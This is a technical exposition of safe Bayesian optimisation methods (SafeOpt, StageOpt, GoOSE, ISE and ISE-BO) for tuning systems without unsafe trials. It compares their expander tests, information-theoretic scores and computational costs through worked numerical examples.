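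Because of step 4, L affects efficiency as well as safety. In the example with one reading, suppose the grid spacing is 0.5. If L is 4, the seed certifies only points within 0.45, so its neighbour at 0.5 is not yet safe. The upper end of its confidence interval, 2.18, would extend this distance to 0.55, so the seed counts as an expander and SafeOpt tries it again to narrow the interval. If L is 5, even the upper end reaches only 0.44, and the safe set never grows, although the GP test with β = 2 would have certified the neighbour at once. Because a single L covers the whole domain, one steep region can cause this kind of delay everywhere.

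Setting L too low risks an unsafe trial. It also wastes trials, because points far from the boundary count as expanders. In the example with the left limit at −0.8, the interval at that limit has an upper end of 2.65, and the nearest uncertified point is 2.12 away. The limit is therefore an expander with L = 1 but not with L = 2. With L = 1, a method that only explores would run the next trial there, because its interval is the widest.

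The expander test is crude even with a perfect L. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues define a function g_n(x) that counts how many new points x might certify, but the algorithm uses only whether the count is above zero. It therefore treats a point that could certify at most one neighbour the same as a point that could certify half the domain, and chooses whichever has the wider interval. The test also assumes the most favourable value in the interval, however improbable that value is. Step 4 also ignores whether the new points could contain a better setting than the best one so far.

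### An expander test without L

Berkenkamp and colleagues replace step 4 with a test on the GP itself. For each safe x, the computer adds an imaginary noise-free reading at x, equal to the upper confidence bound there, and recomputes the model. If any new point then passes the safety test, x is an expander.

The effect of the imaginary reading on another point z depends on ρ, the updated correlation ρ_n(x, z) between the two. The mean at z rises by ρβ_nσ_n(z) and the standard deviation shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ²), so the new lower bound at z is

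μ_n(z) − β_nσ_n(z)·(√(1 − ρ²) − ρ).

This equals the current lower bound when ρ = 0, and it is higher when ρ is positive. Just outside the safe set, the current lower bound is only slightly below zero. So on a continuous domain, every safe point that is positively correlated with a point on the boundary passes the test, however weak the correlation.

In the one-reading example, both the seed and the point at 0.8 are expanders in the continuous case. The seed's value is already nearly certain, but a hypothetical reading of 2.18 there would still move the edge of the safe set from 0.82 to 0.88. An optimistic reading at 0.8 would move it to 1.91. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, the seed is not an expander, because the next uncertified point is at 0.9. The grid spacing therefore plays part of the role of L, although nobody chose it for that purpose.

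In the two-reading example, −0.8 also passes the test, since an optimistic reading there would raise the lower bound at x = 1.4 from −0.21 to 0.20. The next trial goes to −0.8 because its interval is the widest. With L = 2, the original test would have ruled this point out for exploration. If f = s, the point would still be a potential maximiser and could be worth trying for that reason.

In practice the rule often works better than this example suggests. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the most uncertain points are usually on the boundary of the safe set, which is where the set expands. In their quadrotor run of 30 trials, the first few were close to the seed, the next were spread out coarsely to enlarge the safe set, and the last clustered around the best controller. High readings in the coarse trials also helped the optimisation by ruling out many potential maximisers elsewhere.

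The test takes a lot of computation because each candidate needs its own imaginary reading and updated model. Berkenkamp and colleagues reduce the work by first finding the widest interval among the potential maximisers. Only safe points with wider intervals can affect the choice, and there are often few or none. The computer checks them from widest to narrowest and stops at the first expander.

This shortcut still needs a grid. The quadrotor had two parameters, and 100 values of each gave 10,000 combinations. Four parameters at the same resolution would give 100 million. In their 2022 paper, Bottero and colleagues criticise most earlier methods for relying on a discretised domain and say these methods cannot be extended directly to continuous domains.

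Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, replace the grid with numerical optimisation. They solve one problem to find the widest confidence interval among the potential optimisers. They solve another over pairs of points, a safe x and an uncertified x′, with a penalty if an optimistic reading at x would not certify x′. On an industrial precision motion system, this took about a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive search. A numerical solver may stop at a local maximum, so the trial may not be at the most uncertain point, though it can still be safe. The reformulation reduces computing time but keeps SafeOpt's criterion for which trials are worth running.

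### StageOpt: expand first, then optimise

When f and s are separate functions, SafeOpt has to compare the widths of their intervals. If f is a force in newtons and s a temperature margin in degrees, the result depends on the units. Expressing the force in millinewtons would make its intervals a thousand times wider, and SafeOpt would then run nearly every trial at points where f is uncertain.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this comparison by splitting the run into two stages. In the first, StageOpt considers only the expanders and tries the one with the widest interval for the constraint. In the second, it maximises the upper confidence bound of f within the safe set. Any other standard acquisition function could replace the upper confidence bound, and the two they tried, expected improvement and probability of improvement,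 gave similar results.

The split also helps when the two functions need different measurements. A doctor could spend the first stage asking patients only whether a stimulation is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

Like SafeOpt, StageOpt needs either L or the GP-based expander test. It also needs a rule for ending the first stage. In theory, the stage ends when all the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε. In their simulations, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues ended it when the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 of the 100 trials at the latest. StageOpt enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner, although the two were similar in the simplest case, which had one constraint. The constraints in these simulations varied a tenth as much as the objective, which is the kind of mismatch StageOpt was designed to handle.

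Its weakness is that the first stage does not use the objective. It runs trials on every part of the boundary, including parts where f is clearly poor, and if the budget runs out during this stage, no deliberate optimisation has taken place.

The clinical test illustrates how long expansion can take. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues ran 564 stimulation trials over ten weeks to improve one tetraplegic patient's grip. Between iterations 300 and 400, the physicians became confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region. The results were clearly better than those from the physicians' own best choice only after about iteration 400. None of the patterns tried was unsafe. The method assumes that the patient's response to a given pattern stays the same over time, but some of the improvement over the ten weeks could have come from recovery.

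### GoOSE: expand only where an optimiser needs it

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, object to SafeOpt and StageOpt for treating the full exploration of the safe set as a stand-in for the real goal. Their alternative, Goal Oriented Safe Exploration (GoOSE), is an add-on to an ordinary optimiser that knows nothing about safety. It keeps two sets of points. The pessimistic set contains the points certified as safe. The optimistic set also contains those that could still prove safe if the constraint were as high as its upper bounds allow. The procedure is as follows:

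1. The optimiser proposes a point x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is already certified, the trial takes place there and the optimiser receives the reading of f.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified points by a priority score, such as closeness to x*. It takes as its target the highest-ranked points that some safe point might certify.
4. Among the safe points that might certify the target, and whose intervals are still wider than ε, it measures s at the most uncertain one.
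5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until x* is either certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case the optimiser proposes another point.

Step 4 still uses uncertainty sampling, but over a small set of points close to the target. If every uncertified point has the same priority, the method goes back to exploring everything.

In the one-reading example with f = s, the upper confidence bound peaks at 0.83, just beyond the safe set's edge at 0.82. If the optimiser uses this bound as its score, GoOSE has to expand the safe set only slightly before it can run the trial at 0.83. A reading of 1.4 at x = 0.8 would be more than enough. If the peak were inside the safe set, GoOSE would not use any trials for expansion.

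Turchetta and colleagues compared the three methods on random functions in one and two dimensions, using the GP test in place of L and a multiplier of 3. GoOSE had the lowest average regret, and its lead was larger in two dimensions, where the boundary contains more points. They set f equal to s in these tests, so points near the safety limit had the lowest values the constraint allows, which made exploring the whole boundary especially wasteful. If the best settings were close to the safety limit, as they often are when an engineer tunes a machine for speed, GoOSE would also have to explore more of the boundary, and its advantage would probably be smaller.

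In another simulation, a Mars rover had to find a path to a goal without crossing steep slopes. GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the measurements needed by an earlier method, which explores without taking the goal into account.

GoOSE depends heavily on the optimiser's proposals. Early in a run, the upper bounds on the constraint are high almost everywhere, so the optimistic set can cover most of the domain. An optimiser that favours unexplored areas may then propose distant, unsafe points. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started their quadrotor at gains of (0.1, 0.1), which make it unstable. GoOSE would not test those gains, but it could run many safe trials working towards them before ruling them out. In the worst case it explores the whole reachable region, as the other methods do.

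The engineer must also choose the priority score, and the safety guarantee holds for any score, even a bad one. Turchetta and colleagues suggest planning a path of intermediate points towards x* and giving the highest priority to the path with the lowest total weight. One of their suggestions for the weight of a step is the inverse of the mutual information between a point and x*, so that the path runs through points that are informative about x*. In their optimisation tests, they instead used equal weights for all neighbouring points. The score only ranks the targets outside the safe set. GoOSE still chooses which safe point to try by the width of its interval, so, like SafeOpt and StageOpt, it may choose a very noisy point where a reading would barely narrow the interval.

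## Choosing the point that says most about safety elsewhere

Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), which Bottero and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses the trial expected to give the most information about whether some other setting is safe. In the example with two readings and a left limit at −0.8, uncertainty sampling picked −0.8 because the standard deviation was largest there. ISE picks the right-hand edge of the safe set, at 1.32, where a reading gives far more information about whether settings further right are safe.

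### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation is an older problem, which *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines as classifying every point of the domain by whether an unknown function is above or below a threshold there, with as few measurements as possible. If the function is s and the threshold is 0, the points above the threshold are the safe settings. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) notes that locating the boundary is a different goal from learning all the function's values well or finding its maximum.

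*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) presents an early method that uses Gaussian processes. According to *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), the method uses a confidence interval at each point to classify it as above the threshold, below it or still undecided, and these classifications guide the next measurement.

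Another well-known rule, the straddle heuristic of Bryan and colleagues, gives each point the score

1.96σ_n(x) − |μ_n(x) − h|,

where h is the threshold. The score is high where the model is uncertain and its prediction is close to h. If it is negative, the chance that the point lies on the opposite side of the threshold from its prediction is below 2.5%. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed 1.96 with the square root of a number drawn at random before each measurement, from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* uses the probabilities themselves, and looks for the point where the chances of being above and below the threshold are closest to equal.

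These rules choose points whose safety is uncertain and measure them directly, which safe exploration does not allow. With β = 2, every point that passes the safety test has a mean at least two standard deviations above zero, so its straddle score is negative and the rule classifies it as safe. All the points still in doubt are outside the safe set. ISE therefore uses two points, a safe point x to measure and a second point z to learn about.

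### The information gain

For any z, the model gives the probability that z is unsafe as

p_n(z) = Φ(−μ_n(z)/σ_n(z)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The entropy H_n(z) of the answer to "is z safe?" therefore depends only on the ratio R = μ_n(z)/σ_n(z). It is 0.693 nats when R is 0, 0.437 when R is 1 or −1, 0.109 at 2 or −2, and 0.010 at 3 or −3.

ISE uses the mutual information I_n(x, z) between a reading at x and this answer, which is H_n(z) minus the entropy expected after the reading. It runs these steps:

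1. Update the GP and the safe set with the latest reading.
2. Find the pair (x, z) with the largest I_n(x, z), where x must be in the safe set and z can be anywhere in the domain.
3. Run the trial at x.

The computer discards z after the second step, and the next round may settle on a different one.

The point z can be anywhere, including inside the safe set or at x itself. The most uncertain points are usually outside the safe set, so ISE learns about those first. Once it has learned what it can about them, the largest remaining information gains are inside the safe set, and the trials move there. Bottero and colleagues use this behaviour in their convergence proof.

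### An approximation with a closed form

The entropy formula contains the logarithm of Φ, and the entropy's average over a normally distributed reading has no closed form. A computer could evaluate this one-dimensional integral numerically for any given pair, but a search over pairs needs the value at thousands of them and runs much faster with a formula that can also be differentiated.

Bottero and colleagues noticed that the entropy, plotted against R, looks almost exactly like a bell curve. For small R, the entropy is ln 2 − R²/π plus smaller terms. A bell curve a·exp(−R²/(2b)) is a − aR²/(2b) plus smaller terms. The two match if a = ln 2 and b = (π ln 2)/2, which gives

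H_n(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−R²/(π ln 2)).

At R = 1 the approximation gives 0.438 nats instead of 0.437, and at R = 2 it gives 0.110 instead of 0.109.

The next step is to work out how a reading at x changes R. The change depends on the quantity

q = ρ_n²(x, z) · σ_n²(x)/(σ_n²(x) + σ_ν²),

which is the share of the variance at z that the reading removes. The first factor is the squared correlation between the constraint's values at x and z. The second is the share of the reading's variance that comes from uncertainty about the constraint rather than from noise.

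After the reading, the standard deviation at z is σ_n(z)√(1 − q), whatever the reading turns out to be. The mean at z moves up or down by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation √q·σ_n(z). The new ratio R is therefore also normally distributed, and the average of a bell curve over a normal distribution has an exact formula. Subtracting that average from the current entropy gives the ISE score for the pair:

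Î_n(x, z) = ln 2 · [exp(−0.459R²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − 0.082q)) · exp(−0.459R²/(1 − 0.082q))].

Here 0.459 is 1/(π ln 2), 0.082 is 1 − 2/(π ln 2), and R is the ratio before the trial. The only approximation is the bell curve.

Unlike the expander test of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the ISE score requires no trial updates of the model. It averages over all possible readings, weighted by probability, and depends only on the current means, variances and correlations.

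The same bell curve appears in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* by Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011). In their problem, each measurement returns only a yes/no label, and the probability of "yes" is Φ(f(x)) for an unknown function f. To find the most informative x, they needed the label's entropy averaged over the possible values of f(x). They approximated the entropy at each value by exp(−f(x)²/(π ln 2)) bits. Multiplying by ln 2 converts this to nats and gives Bottero and colleagues' formula. Houlsby and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier use of the approximation. Bottero and colleagues present it as their own derivation, and neither of their papers cites the 2011 paper.

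The approximation's error never exceeds 0.003 bits (about 0.002 nats) and is largest when the argument is about ±2.05. In the older paper, Houlsby and colleagues tested the approximation on a cancer dataset. It sometimes led to a different choice of point, which lost 0.16% of the information available from the best point. A second approximation, of the GP's posterior, lost about 7.5%. They needed it because yes/no labels make the exact posterior intractable. ISE avoids this second loss because its readings are numbers with normally distributed noise.

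### What the score depends on

The formula depends on the doubt about z, the correlation between x and z, and the reliability of a reading at x. Bottero and colleagues prove that the score always falls as R² grows, and always rises with the squared correlation and the variance at x. Correlation and reliability affect the score only through their product q, so a weakly correlated point with little noise can score the same as a strongly correlated point with more noise.

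The score rises more than proportionally with q. When z has even odds of being safe, a reading that removes a quarter of its variance gives 0.087 nats, half gives 0.193, and nine tenths gives 0.465. Removing all of it would give the full 0.693. Telling which side of zero a value lies on requires knowing the value fairly precisely, so ISE tends to prefer one strong clue to several weak ones.

For the two-reading example, the table gives the formula's score for trials at the two ends of the safe set, −0.8 and 1.32, and several choices of z.

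| z | Probability that z is unsafe | Share of variance removed by a trial at 1.32 | Score of a trial at 1.32 | Score of a trial at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 3% | 94% | 0.097 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 92% | 0.274 | 0.025 |
| 1.7 | 26% | 86% | 0.353 | 0.027 |
| 2.0 | 39% | 71% | 0.299 | 0.018 |
| 2.5 | 47% | 39% | 0.141 | 0.005 |

For the trial at 1.32, the score first rises as z moves farther away, because the safety of z becomes less certain, and then falls because the correlation weakens. The score peaks at z of about 1.72, roughly 0.4 beyond the edge of the safe set. A point just outside the safe set scores much lower because the model already gives it a 97% probability of being safe.

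A trial at −0.8 gives the most information about whether −0.8 itself is safe. Under the model, that point has a 0.7% chance of being unsafe, and a reading would remove nearly all of that doubt, a gain of 0.039 nats. The trial at 1.32 still scores about nine times as much. ISE thus finds the edge that can expand, and needs no Lipschitz constant, expander test or grid to do so.

The score contains neither L nor β, which Bottero and colleagues count as an advantage because the engineer has no extra parameter to tune. The GP's own settings therefore matter more. The length-scale determines how far beyond the edge z can be before a reading at the edge stops being informative about z.

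The prior mean also affects the score. With a prior mean of zero and a safety threshold of zero, every setting far from the data is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so its entropy is at its maximum. If the engineer used a prior mean one standard deviation below the threshold, distant settings would start with an 84% chance of being unsafe and an entropy of 0.437 nats. The score for learning about them would be lower, even though the data were the same.

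### Readings with different noise levels

A reading can only show whether z is safe if the reading is reliable. Suppose candidates A and B each have a squared correlation of 0.5 with z, where the constraint's predicted value is 0. The constraint's variance is slightly higher at B, but the noise there is much stronger.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the constraint, σ_n²(x) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Noise variance, σ_ν² | 0.05 | 1 |
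| Share of the reading's variance not due to noise | 0.889 | 0.333 |
| Squared correlation with z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the variance at z removed, q | 0.444 | 0.167 |
| ISE score | 0.167 nats | 0.056 nats |

Uncertainty sampling picks B, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4. ISE picks A, which scores about three times as high as B. Exact numerical integration gives the same two scores to three decimal places, so the choice of A does not depend on the bell-curve approximation.

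The noise at B limits its score, which would rise only to 0.119 nats even if B were perfectly correlated with z. It would take 16 readings at B to remove as much variance at z as one reading at A. If the noise variance at B were also 0.05, B would score 0.171 nats and ISE would pick it too.

A rule based on information about the whole function would pick A, as ISE does, because a reading at A gives 1.10 nats of that information and a reading at B gives 0.20. The benefit in this example comes from taking the noise into account at all, whereas in the two-reading example, where the noise is constant, it comes from choosing readings for what they reveal about safety elsewhere.

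Earlier methods outside safe exploration also took account of noise. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) covers problems where the experimenter can choose between several noise levels at different costs. Houlsby and colleagues compared their method with maximum entropy sampling, which picks the measurement whose outcome is hardest to predict. This rule confuses the two sources of uncertainty, so it can favour measurements that are hard to predict only because they are random, and repeating these adds little information. It performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes.

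Uncertainty sampling is less vulnerable because σ_n excludes the noise, so noise neither attracts nor deters it. In the earlier one-reading example, where the noise is strong beyond 0.5 on either side, it picks the noisy edge at 0.82. ISE would pick 0.5 or, by symmetry, −0.5, the low-noise points closest to the edges. The best score there is 0.18 nats, compared with 0.07 at the edge, where readings are unreliable.

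This only works if the engineer knows how the noise varies. If the software used a noise variance of 0.05 everywhere, ISE would score B higher and choose it, as uncertainty sampling does. An engineer who doesn't know the noise levels could estimate them by repeating trials, but those repeats use up some of the trials that ISE is meant to save.

### Counting "unsafe" as much as "safe"

The formula uses only the square of R, so the score doesn't depend on whether z is probably safe or probably unsafe. For example, a z with R = 1 has a 16% chance of being unsafe, and a z with R = −1 has an 84% chance. If a reading would remove 80% of the variance at either point, the score is 0.242 nats in both cases. With β = 2, however, the reading has a 55% chance of certifying the first point as safe and only a 1.7% chance of certifying the second.

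An engineer who wants a larger safe set gains more from the trial that certifies z as safe than from the one that shows z is unsafe, because certifying z enlarges the safe set at once. Without certification, z was already off limits, so learning that it is unsafe doesn't change whether the engineer can use it. That result can still save effort indirectly, because the score for z then drops and later trials go elsewhere.

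Other criteria reward only evidence that points are above the threshold. For level-set estimation, Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) choose the measurement that maximises the expected volume of the region identified as above the threshold, and they add a variance term to make the choice more robust. A reading that would probably show a region to be below the threshold scores low under this rule. SafeOpt's expander test is also one-sided, because it uses only the most favourable possible reading.

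The symmetry probably matters most near the true boundary of the safe region. There the readings have already shown that the constraint is falling, and the predicted values just outside are negative. ISE may still use several more trials to locate the boundary exactly. That is sensible if the goal is an accurate map of the safe region, but less so if there is unexplored safe ground in another direction.

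### Even odds and the certification line

The entropy is greatest when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, while the safety test with β = 2 admits z only when the probability that it is unsafe is at most 2.3%. A trial that could certify an almost certified point may therefore score lower than one that will almost certainly certify nothing.

Suppose one z has R = 1.9, just short of the line, and another has R = 0. A reading that removes 30% of the variance at the first z gives 0.025 nats of information and has a 66% chance of certifying that z. ISE instead chooses a reading that removes 30% of the variance at the second, because it gives 0.106 nats, more than four times as much, even though it has only a 0.1% chance of certifying the second z.

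The gap widens as the safety test becomes stricter. At the certification line, the remaining entropy is 0.109 nats for β = 2 and 0.010 for β = 3. It is practically zero for the multiplier of 6.72 that the theory required in the one-reading example with B = 3. Under such a strict test, ISE can gain almost no information about the points closest to joining the safe set, so it chooses trials for what they reveal about points much further out.

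This mismatch usually matters less than it appears to. In the two-reading example, the edge at 1.32 is the best place to measure for z = 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0, so the choice of z hardly affects the choice of x. A trial that is informative about a distant point also tends to be informative about the points on the way to it. The mismatch can cause a wrong choice when ISE has to choose between trials in different directions, for instance if a large region on one side of the safe set can almost be certified as safe and little is known about the other side. ISE may then explore the unknown side first and delay an easy expansion.

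ISE scores trials by expected entropy reduction, which includes partial progress towards certification, so it can distinguish between two trials even if neither could certify anything on its own. A score based on the certification line, such as the probability that z passes the safety test after the next reading, would be close to zero whenever certification needs several readings, and would then give the search little guidance.

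### Scoring one point instead of the whole domain

ISE scores each x only by what it reveals about its best z. Bottero and colleagues (2022) give two reasons for not averaging the gain over all z in the domain, which would be a more obvious choice. The integral over the domain is intractable and would require further approximations. They also expect the x chosen by the maximum to have a high average gain as well, "due to the regularity of all involved objects".

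The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because the score for each pair has a closed form. A computer could estimate the average from the scores at a sample of points z, and then search over x alone. The main difficulty is choosing the sample. In one of the paper's test problems, the domain is a square 50 length-scales wide, and a point drawn at random from it has about a 1% chance of lying within three length-scales of a given x in the interior. Nearly all the sampled points would contribute nothing, and the problem gets worse with more parameters. An engineer could sample only near the edge of the safe set, but would then need a rule for what counts as near.

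The second reason is partly right. With a smooth kernel, a reading that is informative about z is also informative about z's neighbours, so the points around a high maximum also have high values. If the kernel has the same length-scale everywhere, these neighbourhoods are similar in extent, but they can contain different numbers of undecided settings. Suppose trial C borders a narrow strip at the edge of the domain with 10 undecided grid points, and trial D borders an open region with 100. Each of these points is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. C removes 60% of the variance at each point in the strip, and D removes 50% at each point in the open region.

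| | Gain per point | Undecided points | Sum of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.244 nats | 10 | 2.4 nats |
| D | 0.193 nats | 100 | 19.3 nats |

Taking the maximum selects C, whereas taking the average would select D by a wide margin. Neither sum is the true information about the whole group, because the answers for neighbouring points overlap and the sum counts the shared part repeatedly. Once ISE has measured C, the gain available there falls and D has the highest score. Choosing C first therefore only delays measuring D, which matters most when few trials are allowed.

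Some methods for level-set estimation take the whole region into account, including Zanette and colleagues' expected-volume method and the algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues. The second picks measurements that shrink a sum of variances over all the points still unclassified. It truncates each variance so that measuring a point more precisely than necessary doesn't count as progress. Both methods would favour D in an example like this one if the experimenter may measure only at C or D.

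### Searching a continuous domain

Finding the best pair means searching over x and z together, which doubles the number of unknowns. The search covers four numbers for the pendulum with its two gains, and ten for a controller with five parameters. Bottero and colleagues use gradient ascent with several restarts. Each run starts from a different pair and moves x and z in the direction in which the score rises fastest, stopping when no small step improves it. x has to stay inside the safe set, while z can move freely. The computer keeps the best result from all the runs.

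The ascent needs the restarts because the score usually has several peaks. In the one-reading example, the two edges at −0.82 and 0.82 have equal scores, and an ascent that starts near one will not find the other. In two or more dimensions, different parts of the boundary can have their own peaks. The points x and z in each starting pair also have to be reasonably close together. If they are many length-scales apart, their correlation is almost zero, and the score is too flat for its slope to give a useful direction.

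The convergence proof assumes that the computer finds the true maximum every time. If the search misses it, the efficiency guarantee may not hold, but the safety guarantee is unaffected.

StageOpt avoids this difficulty by checking every point on a grid. In their two-dimensional comparison, Bottero and colleagues gave it 700 points per dimension, or 490,000 in total. Even in two dimensions, ISE would need a great deal of computation to use such a grid, because it would have to consider up to 240 billion pairs of points. ISE therefore needs gradient ascent in practice, as well as benefiting from it.

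The doubled search also gets harder as the number of parameters grows. For larger problems, Bottero and colleagues adopt the idea behind LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues published in 2019. At each step, the computer draws a random line through the parameter space and searches only that line for the best trial. If z stays on the line too, the search involves two numbers, one position for x and one for z, however many parameters there are. Because the line changes at each step, the trials can gradually move in every direction.

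A random line rarely points in the most useful direction. In ten dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 0.32, so moving one unit along the line covers only about a third of a unit in the desired direction. The software in the 2022 paper reduces this problem by drawing several lines at each step and keeping the best point found on any of them.

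LineBO also changes the comparison with grid methods. The main text of the 2022 paper argues that SafeOpt-like methods are hard to use beyond three dimensions because of their grids, and that ISE can still perform well in four or five. But according to the appendix, both ISE and StageOpt searched along random lines in the five-dimensional test. On a line, 700 grid points give StageOpt the same resolution as before, so the grid is no longer an obstacle. ISE can then only do better through its choice of trial, and the test is no evidence that a full search over ten numbers would succeed.

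## Adding the search for the best safe point

ISE does not use the objective, so on its own it would explore the edge of the safe set before the inside, even if the best setting were inside. An optimiser confined to the safe set, by contrast, stops running trials at the edge once the best point of the current set is unlikely to be there, and the set stops growing. Stenger and colleagues count balancing the expansion of the safe set against the search for its best point as part of the main challenge in safe Bayesian optimisation.

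Bottero and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a one-dimensional example in which f and s are separate functions. They use MES-safe, which applies Max-value Entropy Search (MES) inside the safe set. MES chooses the trial expected to give the most information about the value of the optimum. The best reachable setting initially lies to the right of the safe set. Within the set, the optimum is probably at the left edge, so MES-safe runs its trials there. A trial at the right edge could show that settings further right are safe, but it would give almost no information about the current optimum's value, because the optimum is very unlikely to be there. As a result, MES-safe never expands the set far enough to find the better setting.

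### Information about the optimum's value

Earlier entropy-search methods chose the trial expected to give the most information about the optimum's location. With five parameters, that location is a list of five numbers, and estimating its entropy takes a lot of computation. *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (Wang and Jegelka, 2017) instead uses information about the optimum's value f*, which is a single number however many parameters there are. In the paper's tests, the method found good points at least as quickly as the earlier methods, with far less computation.

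Mutual information is symmetric, so the information that a reading gives about f* equals the information that f* would give about the reading. The second quantity is easier to compute. Without knowing f*, the model predicts a normal distribution for f(x). Anyone who knew f* would also know that f(x) can't exceed it, and could cut off the part of the distribution above f*. The fall in entropy from this cut gives the MES score, averaged over the possible values of f*:

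α_MES(x) = average over f* of [t·φ(t)/(2Φ(t)) − ln Φ(t)], with t = (f* − μ_n(x))/σ_n(x).

Here μ_n and σ_n are the mean and standard deviation for the objective, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. t is the number of standard deviations by which the possible optimum lies above the prediction at x. The expression in brackets falls from 0.693 nats at t = 0 to 0.317 at t = 1, 0.078 at t = 2 and 0.008 at t = 3. A point therefore scores well if its mean is high enough, or its uncertainty large enough, that its value could plausibly reach the optimum.

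Computing the average requires samples of f*. Wang and Jegelka give two ways to get them. The first draws whole functions from the GP and finds the maximum of each. The second, which is faster, replaces the domain with a dense grid and treats the function values at the grid points as independent. It then fits a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the maximum of many random numbers, and draws the samples from it.

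Treating neighbouring points as independent makes the sampled optimum too high. The median maximum of independent standard normal values rises from 1.5 for ten values to 3.2 for a thousand, whereas a finer grid hardly changes the maximum of a smooth function on a short interval. Perrone, Shcherbatyi and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Max-Value Entropy Search*, found that this bias grew with the number of grid points and led to poor results. They drew the values jointly instead, which took less than a second for 2,000 points. *GIBBON* (2021) reports that Gumbel sampling seemed adequate when trials ran one at a time, and that exact sampling took five times as much computation. That test used an unconstrained problem, whereas Perrone and colleagues were tuning under constraints, so Gumbel sampling may be adequate only for some problems.

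With a single sampled f*, MES chooses the point with the smallest t. Wang and Jegelka show that this is equivalent to maximising an upper confidence bound μ_n + βσ_n, with β set to that smallest t. The rule becomes a version of Safe-UCB when it is restricted to the safe set, and Sui and colleagues had already seen Safe-UCB get stuck at local optima.

### The ISE-BO rule

Bottero and colleagues combine the two searches in ISE-BO. At each step it computes both scores and runs the trial at

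x_{n+1} = the point x in S_n with the largest value of max{α_ISE(x), α_MES(x)},

where α_ISE(x) is the ISE score of x with its best z. In effect, the computer finds the best point under each rule and picks the one with the higher score. The trial returns readings of both f and s, so a trial chosen for one purpose also helps with the other. Nobody knows the whole reachable region during a run, so the MES part can only use the optimum within the current safe set.

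The MES and ISE scores can peak in the same place at first. In an illustration where f and s are the same function, both peak at the edge of the safe set, because the optimum might be there and a trial there gives the most information about the settings beyond it. After more trials at the edge, the optimum is no longer likely to be there, so the MES peak moves inside the set while the ISE peak stays at the edge.

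In the paper's example run, which has separate functions f and s, the trials then alternate between two purposes. Those chosen at n = 0 and n = 8 are likely to expand the safe set, while those at n = 1 and n = 9 are informative about the current optimum. By the end of the run, ISE-BO has identified the best reachable safe setting with high confidence.

The two-reading example illustrates a single choice. Let f = s, so the safe set runs from −0.8 to 1.32 and the best ISE score is 0.353, at 1.32. The table gives the best MES score for three possible values of f*.

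| Sampled f* | Point with the highest MES score | MES score there | MES score at 1.32 | ISE-BO's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | −0.2 | 0.46 | 0.004 | −0.2 |
| 2.2 | −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.001 | 1.32 |
| 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 1.32 |

MES-safe stays well away from the right edge in all three cases. ISE-BO goes there in two of them, and also if it averages the three samples, because the highest average MES score is 0.25. If it uses only one sample, whether it expands the safe set or looks for the optimum depends on which sample it draws. The table also shows that overestimating f* lowers the MES scores and leads ISE-BO to expand more often.

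Taking the larger score can pass over a point that gives more information in total. Suppose one safe point scores 0.30 on both measures, and another scores 0.35 on ISE and 0 on MES. ISE-BO selects the second. If f and s are independent under the model, the two kinds of information add up, so the first point would give 0.60 nats in total, compared with 0.35 for the second.

### Whether the scores are comparable

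Bottero and colleagues say they pair the two scores because both are in nats, but a shared unit doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. ISE measures information about the answer to a yes/no question, so its score can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The optimum's value is continuous, and the information a reading can give about it has no such limit. Before the first trial in the example, the seed is the only safe setting, so its value is the safe optimum, and one reading gives 2.31 nats about it.

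The MES formula doesn't reproduce that figure. For a single sampled f*, it has no upper limit either. For example, an f* one standard deviation below the prediction at x gives 1.08 nats. But the average over accurate samples can't exceed 0.70 nats, which is almost the same as the limit for ISE. The average reaches 0.70 when x is certain to be the best point, because f* is then f(x) itself and t follows a standard normal distribution. Otherwise, f* is at least as high as f(x), which makes t larger and the score lower.

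A more serious mismatch is that the ISE score accounts for noise in the reading of s, whereas the MES formula assumes that the trial reveals f(x) exactly. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022), in *Rectified Max-Value Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization*, point out that MES can therefore overestimate the information gained. For example, if the sampled f* equals the prediction at x and the noise variance equals σ_n²(x), the MES formula gives 0.693 nats, but a calculation that includes the noise gives 0.193. An overestimate of this size could lead ISE-BO to pass up a good opportunity to expand the safe set.

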